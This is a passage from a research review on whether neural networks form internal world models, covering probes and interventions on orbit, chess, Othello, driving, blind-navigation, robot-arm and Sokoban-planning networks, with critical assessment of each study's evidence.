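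Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame three choices in the experiment's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and before training, neighbouring symbols were as unrelated as distant ones. A linear probe on the vectors for these symbols recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud, which would make it hard to compute *r*. However, the probe read only the network's input vectors, and later layers may have represented the coordinates more accurately.

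When Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, small errors built up during rollouts, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the positions in training fixed this, because the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. But given 100 past positions, the network still encoded the shape of the orbit rather than precise forces. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9.

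The third change was to let the network see only the last two positions. The scores then swapped, to about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δ*t*,

*r*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *r*ₜ is now the planet's position at step *t* and *a* is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last is the pull of the sun, and a network that sees only two points cannot avoid it by fitting an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit.

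The same formula makes the force result less impressive, because the acceleration is just a weighted sum of the two inputs and the predicted position. But the formula also applies to the network with the long memory, so the difference between the two networks still reflects how they compute. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so they have not shown that the two-position network would use forces in a new task.

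The results show that a network can find a model of an orbit without finding Newton's laws. An ellipse describes an orbit compactly and accurately, and the network that used it made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one. The ellipse would be much less useful if a second star passed through the system, so whether it is a good enough world model depends on whether anyone needs the network to handle such cases.

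### Searching for the moves that break a chess network

Average scores can hide rare failures, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for them directly. They call a network *sound* if it never predicts an illegal move after a legal sequence. One counterexample disproves soundness, and researchers don't need to decide what probability counts as "allowed".

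The adversary plays white against the network. On each turn, it chooses the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the network's top choice is ever illegal. Balogh and Jelasity compared this adversary with weaker ones, including one that moved at random and one that always played the move to which the network gave the highest probability for white.

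They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods, and played 1,000 games against each, starting from different openings. None was sound. The table covers some of the networks that had ordinary training to predict the next symbol in a game, and gives the share of games in which each made an illegal move.

| Training games | Random opponent | Network's own preferred moves | Strongest attack |
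|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95% | 42% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 85% | 41% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67% | 17% | 97% |
| 16 million human | 11% | 29% | about 39% |
| 16 million human, tested after 60 random moves | 50% | 35% | 86% |

These figures are for whole games, so the networks may have made very few errors per move. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets made legal predictions at least 99.75% of the time.

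The network trained on human games seems by far the most reliable unless the game starts from an unusual position. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it predicts moves that are sensible as well as legal, which tends to return the game to familiar positions. Their other training methods were meant to teach the rules more directly, but did not make the networks reliable. One method used every legal move as a target, instead of only the move played. With human games, this raised the failure rate against a random opponent from 11% to 91%. Many of these networks failed suddenly once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, so their failures are partly due to the length of the game rather than the position.

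Another method trained a linear probe for the board together with the network, in the hope that a better internal board would produce better moves, but it made almost no difference. Attacking the probe by choosing moves that made its board as inaccurate as possible did not help much either. In the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves that this attack produced were legal on the board the probe decoded. In the other 86%, the activations contained enough information to rule out the move the network chose.

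Balogh and Jelasity show that an accurate internal board does not guarantee legal play. Their conclusion that the decoded board has no causal role in predicting moves in most of their networks is too strong. Their probes read only the last layer, and a network that used the board in an earlier layer would not need to use it again there. They also did not edit the board, whereas Karvonen's edits to a different chess network clearly changed its moves.

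### Many narrow rules

If a network represents the board correctly and still breaks the rules, it must be using the board wrongly. A possible explanation comes from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report from a research training programme, co-written by Karvonen. It examines the Othello network in detail and reports that the network works out the board by combining many rules, each covering only a small area.

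When a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is wrong if one of those discs was "mine", and later layers then have to correct it. Other units respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which is useful because corner moves are rare early on.

The second half of the network computes the legal moves from the board. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can each make a particular move legal. Three of the network's eight layers contained units that detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. In the final layer, such units mostly reduced the probability of the move that their pattern makes legal, and switching one off raised that probability by 15 percentage points on average.

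The report's best guess is that the network has only these rules, but it does not rule out a short general algorithm as well. The two are also not clearly distinct. A move is legal if any of its patterns is on the board, so a complete set of perfect pattern detectors would be the rule of the game written out case by case, rather than a rule of thumb. A commenter on the report makes a related point that parallel computers can run a simple program as many local checks, in which the program is hard to recognise. The rules for working out the colours of the discs are a better example of heuristics, since they are sometimes wrong.

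In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) concludes more broadly from this work that there is not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models. She was unimpressed by the first Othello study, because its non-linear probes might have worked out the board themselves. The linear-probe result changed her mind, and she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. She accepts that the network's encoding of the board is causal and relevant to its task. But she also expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use, and she compares a bag of heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions with an ever more complicated system of circles.

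One of her examples is that the Othello network could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. This fairly describes the network's limits, but it is weak evidence about its model of the 8×8 game. The network has no input symbols for the extra squares, so it would be unable to play on the larger board even if its model of the original one were perfect.

A network made of heuristics can still have a world model, because heuristics are a way of computing the state and can compute it accurately. The synthetic Othello network, for example, seems to compute the board with partial rules, yet linear probes read the board almost perfectly, and its continuations nearly always agree when different move sequences reach the same position. When researchers changed how its activations represented one disc, its predictions for several squares changed to match. Disconnected rules that went straight from past moves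 to the next move would have no shared representation of the disc to change.

The chess networks have the opposite problem, since they can output an illegal move even when the correct board can be decoded from them. The taxi networks have a similar problem. Their location can be decoded at least 91% of the time, but their behaviour depends heavily on the route they took to get there. Calling these networks model-free would ignore the information they contain, but predictions of their moves from the decoded state would sometimes be badly wrong, most often in unusual situations.

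Mitchell's criticism is most convincing for dynamics models. Rules tied to particular squares are enough for the Othello network's state model, but they are far from a general procedure for computing the next board from any board and move.

### What this says about larger models

Nearly all of these results come from networks trained from scratch on one narrow kind of data. The largest, used for two of the taxi datasets, had 1.5 billion parameters, and the Othello network had only 25 million. Training on random routes and games helped these networks, so the far more varied text that larger models train on might make them more consistent. But larger models also have room for far more special-purpose rules.

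Vafa and colleagues tried their test on eight large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far allow. Two different lists of clues can leave the same arrangements open, and a consistent model should then accept the same further clues after both. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating, but it treated equivalent lists consistently only 21% of the time. A version of Qwen with 110 billion parameters had the best score on this measure, 53%.

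These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors have improved too much for the scores to describe current systems. The test was also cruder than the one for maps. Without access to token probabilities, Vafa and colleagues had to ask each model in words whether a clue was possible, and a careless answer counts as an inconsistency even if the model represented the arrangements correctly. The gap between solving the puzzle and treating equivalent clues alike seems the result most likely to last, because GPT-4 would have scored full marks on a benchmark that checked only final answers.

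## Maps and object states inside controllers trained from sensors to actions

Most of the networks in the last two sections received only a list of moves or turns and had to infer a world that their input did not show. A controller usually has a camera or another sensor pointed at the world, so it may have much less to infer. Road following is an extreme case, because the camera shows nearly everything the controller needs.

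### Following a road

Carnegie Mellon's road-following programs, which Brooks cited as evidence against models, were soon joined by one that learned. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained a small network to drive the university's test van. Its input was a 30×32 camera image, an 8×32 image from a laser range finder, and one number for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units for turns of different sharpness. After half an hour of training on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, the network could drive the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

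The hidden units learned different representations depending on the training roads, without Pomerleau specifying them. When all the roads had the same width, most units became templates for one to three whole roads in particular positions. When the widths varied, a typical unit detected only one edge of the road and supported a wide range of turns, because the correct turn also depended on the position of the other edge.

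These units carry information about the road, but they contain little of a world model. Each one computes a single weighted sum of the inputs and squashes the result, so whatever it encodes is a simple function of the picture, and under Li and colleagues' conditions such a model is not learned. When roads have a fixed width, the position of the road's centre is not emergent either, because the output is by design the turn that leads to that centre.

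At a fork, ALVINN often output two different steering directions and alternated between them. The image showed both branches, but nothing in the input indicated which one led to the destination, so better edge detection would not have helped. Pomerleau hoped to add a map eventually.

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network at NVIDIA to turn raw pixels from one front camera into steering commands. They never explicitly trained it to detect the outline of a road. To find out which parts of the image it responded to, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, averaged the activations in each layer that processed the image and combined the averages into a mask over the picture. The mask highlighted lane markings, the bases of parked cars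 and grass at the roadside, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. Shifting only the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole picture, while shifting the rest had much less effect.

This is good evidence about which parts of the picture control the steering, but weak evidence about what the network encodes. An edge detector wired directly to the wheel would give the same result, and it would be a relay, like the light beam that closed Herbert's hand. The network also processed one picture at a time, so it kept no information about a parked car once the car left the picture.

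### Traffic lights and other cars

Recent studies examine the internal workings of driving networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that receives a front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. The planner proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and picks the one with the best score. Engineers supplied some of the dynamics as fixed equations that convert the network's outputs, accelerations and turning rates, into paths.

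Gagvani and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has one clear meaning. Groups of features that tended to be active together predicted the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. But the instruction is one of the planner's inputs, so this result does not require a model of the road. When the researchers varied the inputs independently, the instruction and past motion accounted for 67% of the variation in the features without the image. The image accounted for 14.3% alone and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

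Gagvani and colleagues got more informative results from edited pictures. When an image-editing program turned a green traffic light red, a few features changed sharply and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. They then increased individual features that had responded to such edits, without editing the pictures. The effect on braking had the expected sign in 61% of cases, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.17. The planner reacts to the light, but many of the features that change with the light do little to make the planner brake. All of these tests used recorded drives, so the planner's choices could not affect the next camera images.

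In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked inside driving networks for where nearby vehicles will be in one to four seconds, which, unlike a traffic light, no sensor can show. Their networks receive vehicle positions and road maps instead of camera images, so the hard part of perception is already done. One network learned by imitating recorded drivers, another by trial and error in a simulator, and a third learned to predict the paths of many vehicles at once.

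The probes predicted future positions as squares on an 8×8 grid around the car, with each square 12.5 metres wide. They did better on the networks' activations than on the raw input, so training had made future positions easier to read. But before a collision, the imitation network's activations showed the dangerous area clearly only in the last second. The network that learned by trial and error showed a similar pattern, though there were far fewer collisions to analyse.

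Jeon and colleagues also edited the encoded future of one nearby vehicle at an early layer, then used a second probe at a later layer to read the car's own planned path. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error network and 40 of 64 for the third. Correcting a wrong prediction often restored a sensible plan. This is evidence that the networks use the encoded future in planning, although the effect of each edit was measured with a probe and not by driving the car. In another test, removing all the other vehicles made the cars leave the road more often, even though it should have made driving easier. The networks had therefore come to depend on traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it.

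### Crossing a house without sight

It is hard to tell whether a controller keeps a model if it can see what it needs. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, therefore removed almost all sensing. Their agent moves through simulated copies of real houses. Each trip starts at a random place and has a goal such as "5 metres north, 2 metres west". At every step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. It has no camera or sense of touch. It can go forward 25 cm, turn 10° either way or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal.

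The controller is an LSTM, an older recurrent design, with a memory of 3,072 numbers that starts each trip empty. Training rewarded progress towards the goal, and no part of the network had a layout suited to maps. The table gives its results in houses it had never entered. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path as a percentage of the length of the path taken, averaged over all trips, counting failed trips as zero.

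| Agent | Trips completed | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9 |
| Blind agent without memory | Nearly 0% | – |
| Wall-following algorithm told the better way to turn | 100% | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0 |

The algorithm heads for the goal, following any wall it hits until it gets past. The blind agent took shorter paths even though nobody told it which way to turn. It also spent most of its time near walls, probably because it could locate them only by bumping into them.

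To find out how far back the memory went, Wijmans and colleagues varied how many recent observations the trained agent could use. Performance improved up to about 1,000 observations, which covered 89 metres of travel on average. Because the agent had never been trained with a shortened memory, they also trained new agents under fixed memory limits. These did better than the original agent did with its memory shortened, but even at 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, they did not match the original with its full memory.

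### What the blind agent remembers

A linear probe on the agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. The agent has no collision sensor, so it must infer a collision from having moved less than a full forward step. That requires remembering only its previous position, which is much less information than a map contains.

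In one experiment, a second blind agent made the same trip from the same starting point, but began with the memory the first agent had when it reached the goal instead of an empty one. The second agent had the same design as the first but was trained separately, and learned to use such memories during that training. Its path efficiency was 85.0, compared with the first agent's 62.9.

The memory itself accounts for only part of the difference between those two numbers, because the second agent attempted only trips that the first had completed. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 72, so the transplant added about 13 points. A memory from an untrained network that had been moved along the same path added nothing, which means the first agent's training had produced the useful content.

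The memory helped just as much on the return trip, so it can't be just a list of turns. The second agent also left out the first agent's detours and sometimes cut across floor that the first had never crossed. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's mean distance from the nearest point of the first agent's path was 0.32 metres, or 0.55 metres on the return trip. These distances are only one or two steps, so they are better evidence that the second agent cut corners than that it knew about unexplored rooms.

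Since the second agent learned to read the memory, the transplant works partly like a probe. It shows that the memory contains useful spatial information, but not how the first agent uses it. A person has to decide what an ordinary probe looks for, whereas the second agent was trained to reach the goal and had to find whatever in the memory helped. In one version, Wijmans and colleagues also switched off the second agent's position sensor. The agent could still often complete trips of up to five metres, which means it was tracking its position from its actions and the inherited memory.

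They also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the floor area it shared with the real plan by the total floor area in the two plans combined, counting shared area once. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory. The decoder was a deep network that could learn what houses are usually like. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor, so some of each plan came from the decoder. The higher score for the trained network still shows that its memory contributed, but these plans would not count as evidence under a definition that allows only simple probes.

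The memory also leaves out some detail about detours. A decoder that predicted where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier made larger errors for places on detours. Detours were common. In a sample of 216 trips, 62% included at least one loop, and the average loop was about eight metres long. An agent that has found its way past a dead end has little use for the exact route it took there, and leaving out that detail partly explains the second agent's shorter paths.

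Wijmans and colleagues call this a map in the loose sense of a spatial representation that supports behaviour such as shortcuts. Some neuroscientists set a stricter standard for a "cognitive map", which includes the ability to reach a goal without being told the starting point. Except in the test with the sensor off, the blind agent always received its position, so it had to learn where the obstacles were but didn't have to work out its own location.

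### One familiar house, or a camera

When Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single house, the agents completed every trip there by almost the shortest possible path, without following walls, but never reached the goal in other houses. The agents used coordinates fixed to the house, so the same coordinates always referred to the same spot. Training could therefore store in the weights the right direction for each combination of position and goal.

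Sighted agents gave mixed results. With the same kind of floor-plan decoder, a trained agent with a depth camera had a slightly lower overlap score than an untrained one (40.1% against 42.9%), but a higher score on a measure that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that a map may emerge only when the task has no easier solution. They add that a sighted agent might keep a sparser map, such as a graph of connected places, and rely on the camera for the details. Toto's landmark map was such a graph.

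### Predicting what a robot arm will change

A robot arm at a table needs a map less, since its camera shows most of the scene, but it may need to predict the effects of its movements. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for such predictions in OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters. Such models control robots by mapping camera images and an instruction directly to actions. OpenVLA learned this mapping by imitating recorded demonstrations.

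Reading the current scene from its activations would prove little, because the scene is in the picture. Molinari and colleagues therefore probed for changes. Let *eₜ* be the embedding of the camera image at step *t*, a list of numbers that summarises the image, averaged over all its patches. The target is

Δ*e* = *eₜ₊ₖ* − *eₜ*,

the difference between this summary now and *k* steps later, for *k* = 1, 3, 10 and 30. The probes had to predict it from activations at layer 7, 15, 22 or 30. The data came from 400 episodes in four sets of simulated tasks. The best probes had an *R*² of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead, depending on the set, and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead. Single steps are harder because small changes are mostly noise.

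As a baseline, Molinari and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the current embedding alone, and these did worse in every comparison. None of the 123 probes they tested with randomly shuffled targets could predict them. The best probes used layer 7 to predict one step ahead and layers 15 or 22 to predict furthest ahead. An early, less trained version of OpenVLA showed little sign of the effect.

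The embedding baseline is a sensible check because a good enough probe could itself learn how scenes change. Molinari and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a weighted sum of a large enough set of features can predict any measurable quantity *k* steps ahead to any desired accuracy. That theorem explains why a probe might succeed, but it would apply to any sufficiently rich features, whether or not the network used them to make predictions.

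The activations may have beaten the embedding for other reasons. Averaging over patches discards much of the information about where things are, but the network's layers mix information between patches, so their averages may retain more of it. Twelve of the 16 best probes received the embedding as well as the activations, so they had everything the baseline had. The activations also contain the movement the robot is about to make. If the arm is about to go left, a probe can predict a picture with the arm further left, even if the network hasn't computed any consequences of the movement. A probe that received the current embedding and the chosen action would have been a useful extra baseline.

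Even without these doubts, the result would fall short of a dynamics model as defined earlier. All the transitions followed actions that OpenVLA itself chose, so the probes could not show what it encodes about other actions, which makes this an orrery with one crank in Andreas's terms. Molinari and colleagues describe their baseline as causally linking the model's computations to a world model, but they did not edit any activations or show that the predicted changes influence what the robot does.

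Molinari and colleagues propose using such predictions to veto actions. A probe would predict the change in the scene, and a sparse autoencoder would break that prediction down into features people can understand. If the robot was about to pick up a mug, for example, the "mug" feature should weaken on the table and strengthen at the gripper. A person could then approve or stop the action. They did not train the autoencoder, however, and they averaged over patches, which removed the locations the scheme needs.

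The probes would also have to improve a great deal. When predicting one step ahead, they leave more than 80% of the variation unexplained. They do better thirty steps ahead, but only if the robot continues to behave as usual, and a veto matters most when it does not. Less ambitious monitors do not predict the scene. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) trains linear probes on another robot policy, π0.5, to monitor it as it runs, and *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) detects signs of coming failures in a driving network's activations. These monitors only require the activations to contain warning signs, so the network need not have a world model.

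### Later tests on robot policies

Later studies of robot policies address some of the gaps in the OpenVLA study. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) asks about actions that the robot might take but has not taken. If *x* is the current state, *λ*(*x*) the activations and *u* a candidate series of actions, the probe predicts a physical quantity after those actions as

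⟨*λ*(*x*), *γ*(*u*)⟩,

a weighted sum of the activations with a different set of weights, *γ*(*u*), for each *u*. On a version of OpenVLA, these linear probes, and edits based on them, were competitive with much more flexible methods. This adds more cranks to the orrery, but the knowledge of what each action does could be in *γ*, which the researchers supply, instead of in the network. The edits are better evidence that the activations matter for control.

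*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a way to test whether activations encode which object the robot should pick up or where it should reach. The method copies activations from a second run into the first. Suppose the second run asks for a different object, which lies where the first run's target was. If the copied activations encode the object, the arm should go to wherever that object lies in the first scene. If they encode the location, the arm should carry on as before. When both runs ask for the same object but it lies in different places, the arm should change course only if the activations encode the location. An ordinary probe could succeed whichever of the two the activations encode, because in most scenes the target's identity determines its location.

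*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) changes "ketchup" to "milk" in the instruction while keeping the scene and the robot's starting position fixed, so a probe for the requested object can't succeed just by recognising the scene. As the title suggests, the robot's activations may encode the request without that information controlling what the arm does.

### When a controller needs a map

The navigation results suggest that a controller forms a map when its current observation is not enough to choose an action and its surroundings vary, and that the map keeps only what the task needs. For example, suppose a blind robot reaches the middle of a long wall with one gap, which is at the left end in some houses and at the right end in others. It tries the left end, finds no gap, and comes back to the middle. Its sensors can now give the same readings as when it arrived, but it should go right. Like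 the corridor robot at its two identical junctions, it needs memory, in this case to know that the left end is closed.

The robot would need no memory if the gap were on the left in every house, because training could build "go left" into the weights, or if it had a camera that showed the gap. In either case, remembering exactly how it got to the closed end would not help. This explains why the agents without memory failed, why the one-house agents succeeded at home, and why the detours were blurred.

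This does not explain why the memory should resemble a map, since the robot could get by with one fact about the wall. For the blind agents, the transplant is the best evidence that the memory holds something more general, because the same memory helped in both directions. But that result also has a fairly ordinary explanation, since an agent that runs into dead ends in training often has to go back the way it came.

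The comparisons behind the pattern are also imperfect. The one-house agents differed from the others in their coordinates as well as in the number of houses. Wijmans and colleagues did not look for a map in these agents' memories, so they showed only that the wall-following disappeared. The sighted agent differed from the blind one in its training houses and its design. A cleaner experiment would vary only the number of houses, or only the range of the sensor, and decode every agent's memory in the same way.

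Jeon and colleagues' driving networks represented other cars' future positions well in ordinary traffic, but for cars that they were about to hit, the signal came too late. The pattern predicts a good representation in both cases, because a driver needs to know early that another car is about to cut in, and the observation does not settle where that car will go. But the training data is mostly ordinary driving, with few close calls. It therefore seems more accurate to say that a network keeps what training has often rewarded it for keeping, rather than "what the task needs", and this may leave out the facts that matter most in an emergency.

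The blind agent's memory closely resembles one of the partial models that Brooks allowed. It covers only the surroundings of the route, fades where the route no longer matters, and serves one kind of task. It is a better example than Toto for arguing that nobody needs to design a model, because nobody designed the blind agent's machinery for mapping. It gives less support to the claim that representations exist only for observers, since the second agent used the memory to take shorter paths without an observer having to interpret it.

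The blind agent almost never reaches its goal without memory, so Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model fails for it. Brooks added that the robot has to sense the world appropriately and often enough, and an agent that can find a wall only by walking into it hardly meets that condition. The sighted agents do meet it, and Wijmans and colleagues could not convincingly find a floor plan in them.

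## Prediction and planning inside networks built without a planner

The blind agent's memory helped it take shorter paths, but Wijmans and colleagues did not test whether the agent could work out where a route leads before taking it. A record of wall locations is only a state model. To try out a route internally, an agent also needs a dynamics model, which predicts the effects of its actions.

It is hard to show that a network plans, because a probe that predicts its next few moves may only be picking up a fixed habit, such as always going around obstacles on the left. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a network as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under the influence of these plans. The usual definitions in reinforcement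 learning also require an explicit world model, so they rule out every model-free network from the start.

### A network that pushes boxes

Bush and colleagues tested these conditions on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid with walls. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The agent can't pull boxes or push two at once, so a box in a corner can't be moved again, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

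The network followed a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network makes three updates to this memory, called *ticks*. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every step. No part of the network was built to predict the next board, and it had no search program. The trained network solved 97.3% of new levels. Guez and colleagues had already found that such networks solve more levels if they have extra time before their first move. This behaviour looks like planning, though complicated heuristics might also produce it.

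For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The board shows neither fact, because both depend on what the agent does later. The researchers scored the probes with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect probe. Linear probes of the network's memory for a 3×3 patch of squares scored 0.92 to 0.94 for each push direction. The same kind of probe scored only 0.40 to 0.42 when applied to that patch of the board instead. The network must have computed the route, because a linear function of nine squares cannot trace one across a whole level.

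The decoded directions mostly join up into routes from boxes to targets. The plan seems to be a map of directions rather than a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Probes for the agent's action a given number of steps ahead had 64 times as many weights as the probes for single squares, but did only modestly better than probes that took the board as input.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

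These arrows change from tick to tick. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the plan had switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target before the plan gave one of them a new target. Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make the patterns visible, so the examples don't show how often the process works. When they removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of their five examples.

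They also made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels to give the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what the agent went on to do.

In another experiment, a box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor that led to a second box and target. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earned an immediate reward but sealed the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra time steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed two extra steps to do so at ten squares and three at fourteen. The decoded plans suggest that longer corridors took more time because the route grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's first move changed only once the route had reached the entrance.

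A simple rule against blocking corridors would not need more time for longer corridors. The result fits local rules that pass information along the corridor a little at a time, but such rules would perform much of the same computation as a search.

### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them in levels with both a short and a long route. They added a fixed direction to the activations, as Nanda and colleagues did to edit the Othello board. Here the direction was the weights that a probe uses to detect an answer such as "push right". They added the weights for "never" at the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights. Each figure in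 the table is an average over five sets of probes.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route (probe / random) | Box takes the long route (probe / random) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The edits marked only the beginning of the long route, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network filled in the rest. This is hard to explain if the edits merely triggered a particular movement. But the "never" edits stayed in place throughout, so an agent without a complete plan might also have found its way around once the short route was closed. Training provides further evidence, since the network's ability to benefit from extra time developed alongside the accuracy of its decoded plans over the first 50 million steps.

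### How a route spreads across the board

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. A *channel* is one of the numbers that the memory holds for every square, and this network has 96 of them across its three layers. The researchers inspected them all and found 59 that mark future paths. A channel for "right", for example, is active on squares from which a box will go right, so researchers can read the plan without a probe. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

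A single row of the board shows roughly how the network builds a route. Suppose there is a box in column 2 and a target in column 6, with nothing in between. The box needs one push to the right from each of columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. Some of the network's weights respond to the box and the target and activate the "right" channel in columns 2 and 5. Other weights spread this activity to neighbouring squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Columns 3 and 4 then become active, which completes the route.

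If there is a wall in column 4, the network produces negative activity there. The same weights spread this negative activity back towards the box until the "right" channel is no longer active at the box, and a route in another direction can then replace it. If two routes are equally good, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, so a route that gains a slight advantage soon suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

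The weights that extend a route encode the fact that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a learned transition model. That seems accurate, because the weights predict how a box's position changes, but the analysis identifies no function that turns the encoding of a whole board into the encoding of the next one. The mechanism also supports predictions about new situations. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but when the researchers made the route-extending weights 1.4 times stronger, it solved a 40×40 level. One level is not much evidence, though the idea for the change came directly from their account of the mechanism.

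Each of these weights is about as simple as one of the Othello network's rules of thumb. Together they resemble *bidirectional search*, a standard method that searches forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. As in Othello, the line between simple local rules and a general algorithm is unclear. But the network has quirks that a textbook search would not. Training penalised every step, yet the activity in the path channels does not reflect the length of a route. Short routes usually win because their halves meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Someone who assumed that the network compares route lengths would have predicted the shorter one.

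The grid-shaped memory supplied a good part of the map. Guez and colleagues' design gives every square of the board its own place in memory, connects neighbouring places, and uses the same weights everywhere. The network therefore didn't have to learn which squares are next to each other, as the Othello network did, or that a push works the same way all over the board. Training produced the arrows and the rules for extending and erasing routes, whereas in Toto, Matarić designed the rule by which excitation spread from the destination. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary signs of planning in a ResNet, a more common design with no memory between moves. But their ResNet keeps the 8×8 layout from one layer to the next, so it doesn't show what would happen without a built-in grid. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

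### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives the current board and picks a move in a single pass through its 15 layers, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has no built-in planner, but it was trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the program. Its input also included some knowledge of how pieces move, because it listed, for every square, the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move.

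Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker network does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook lands on the third move.

They tested this by making a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran the network on the original board, replacing the activations for one square with those from the changed board. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from any square with no special role in the puzzle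 averaged only 0.55.

One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, using one of the 4,096 numbers that control how it moves information between squares. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. A probe also predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

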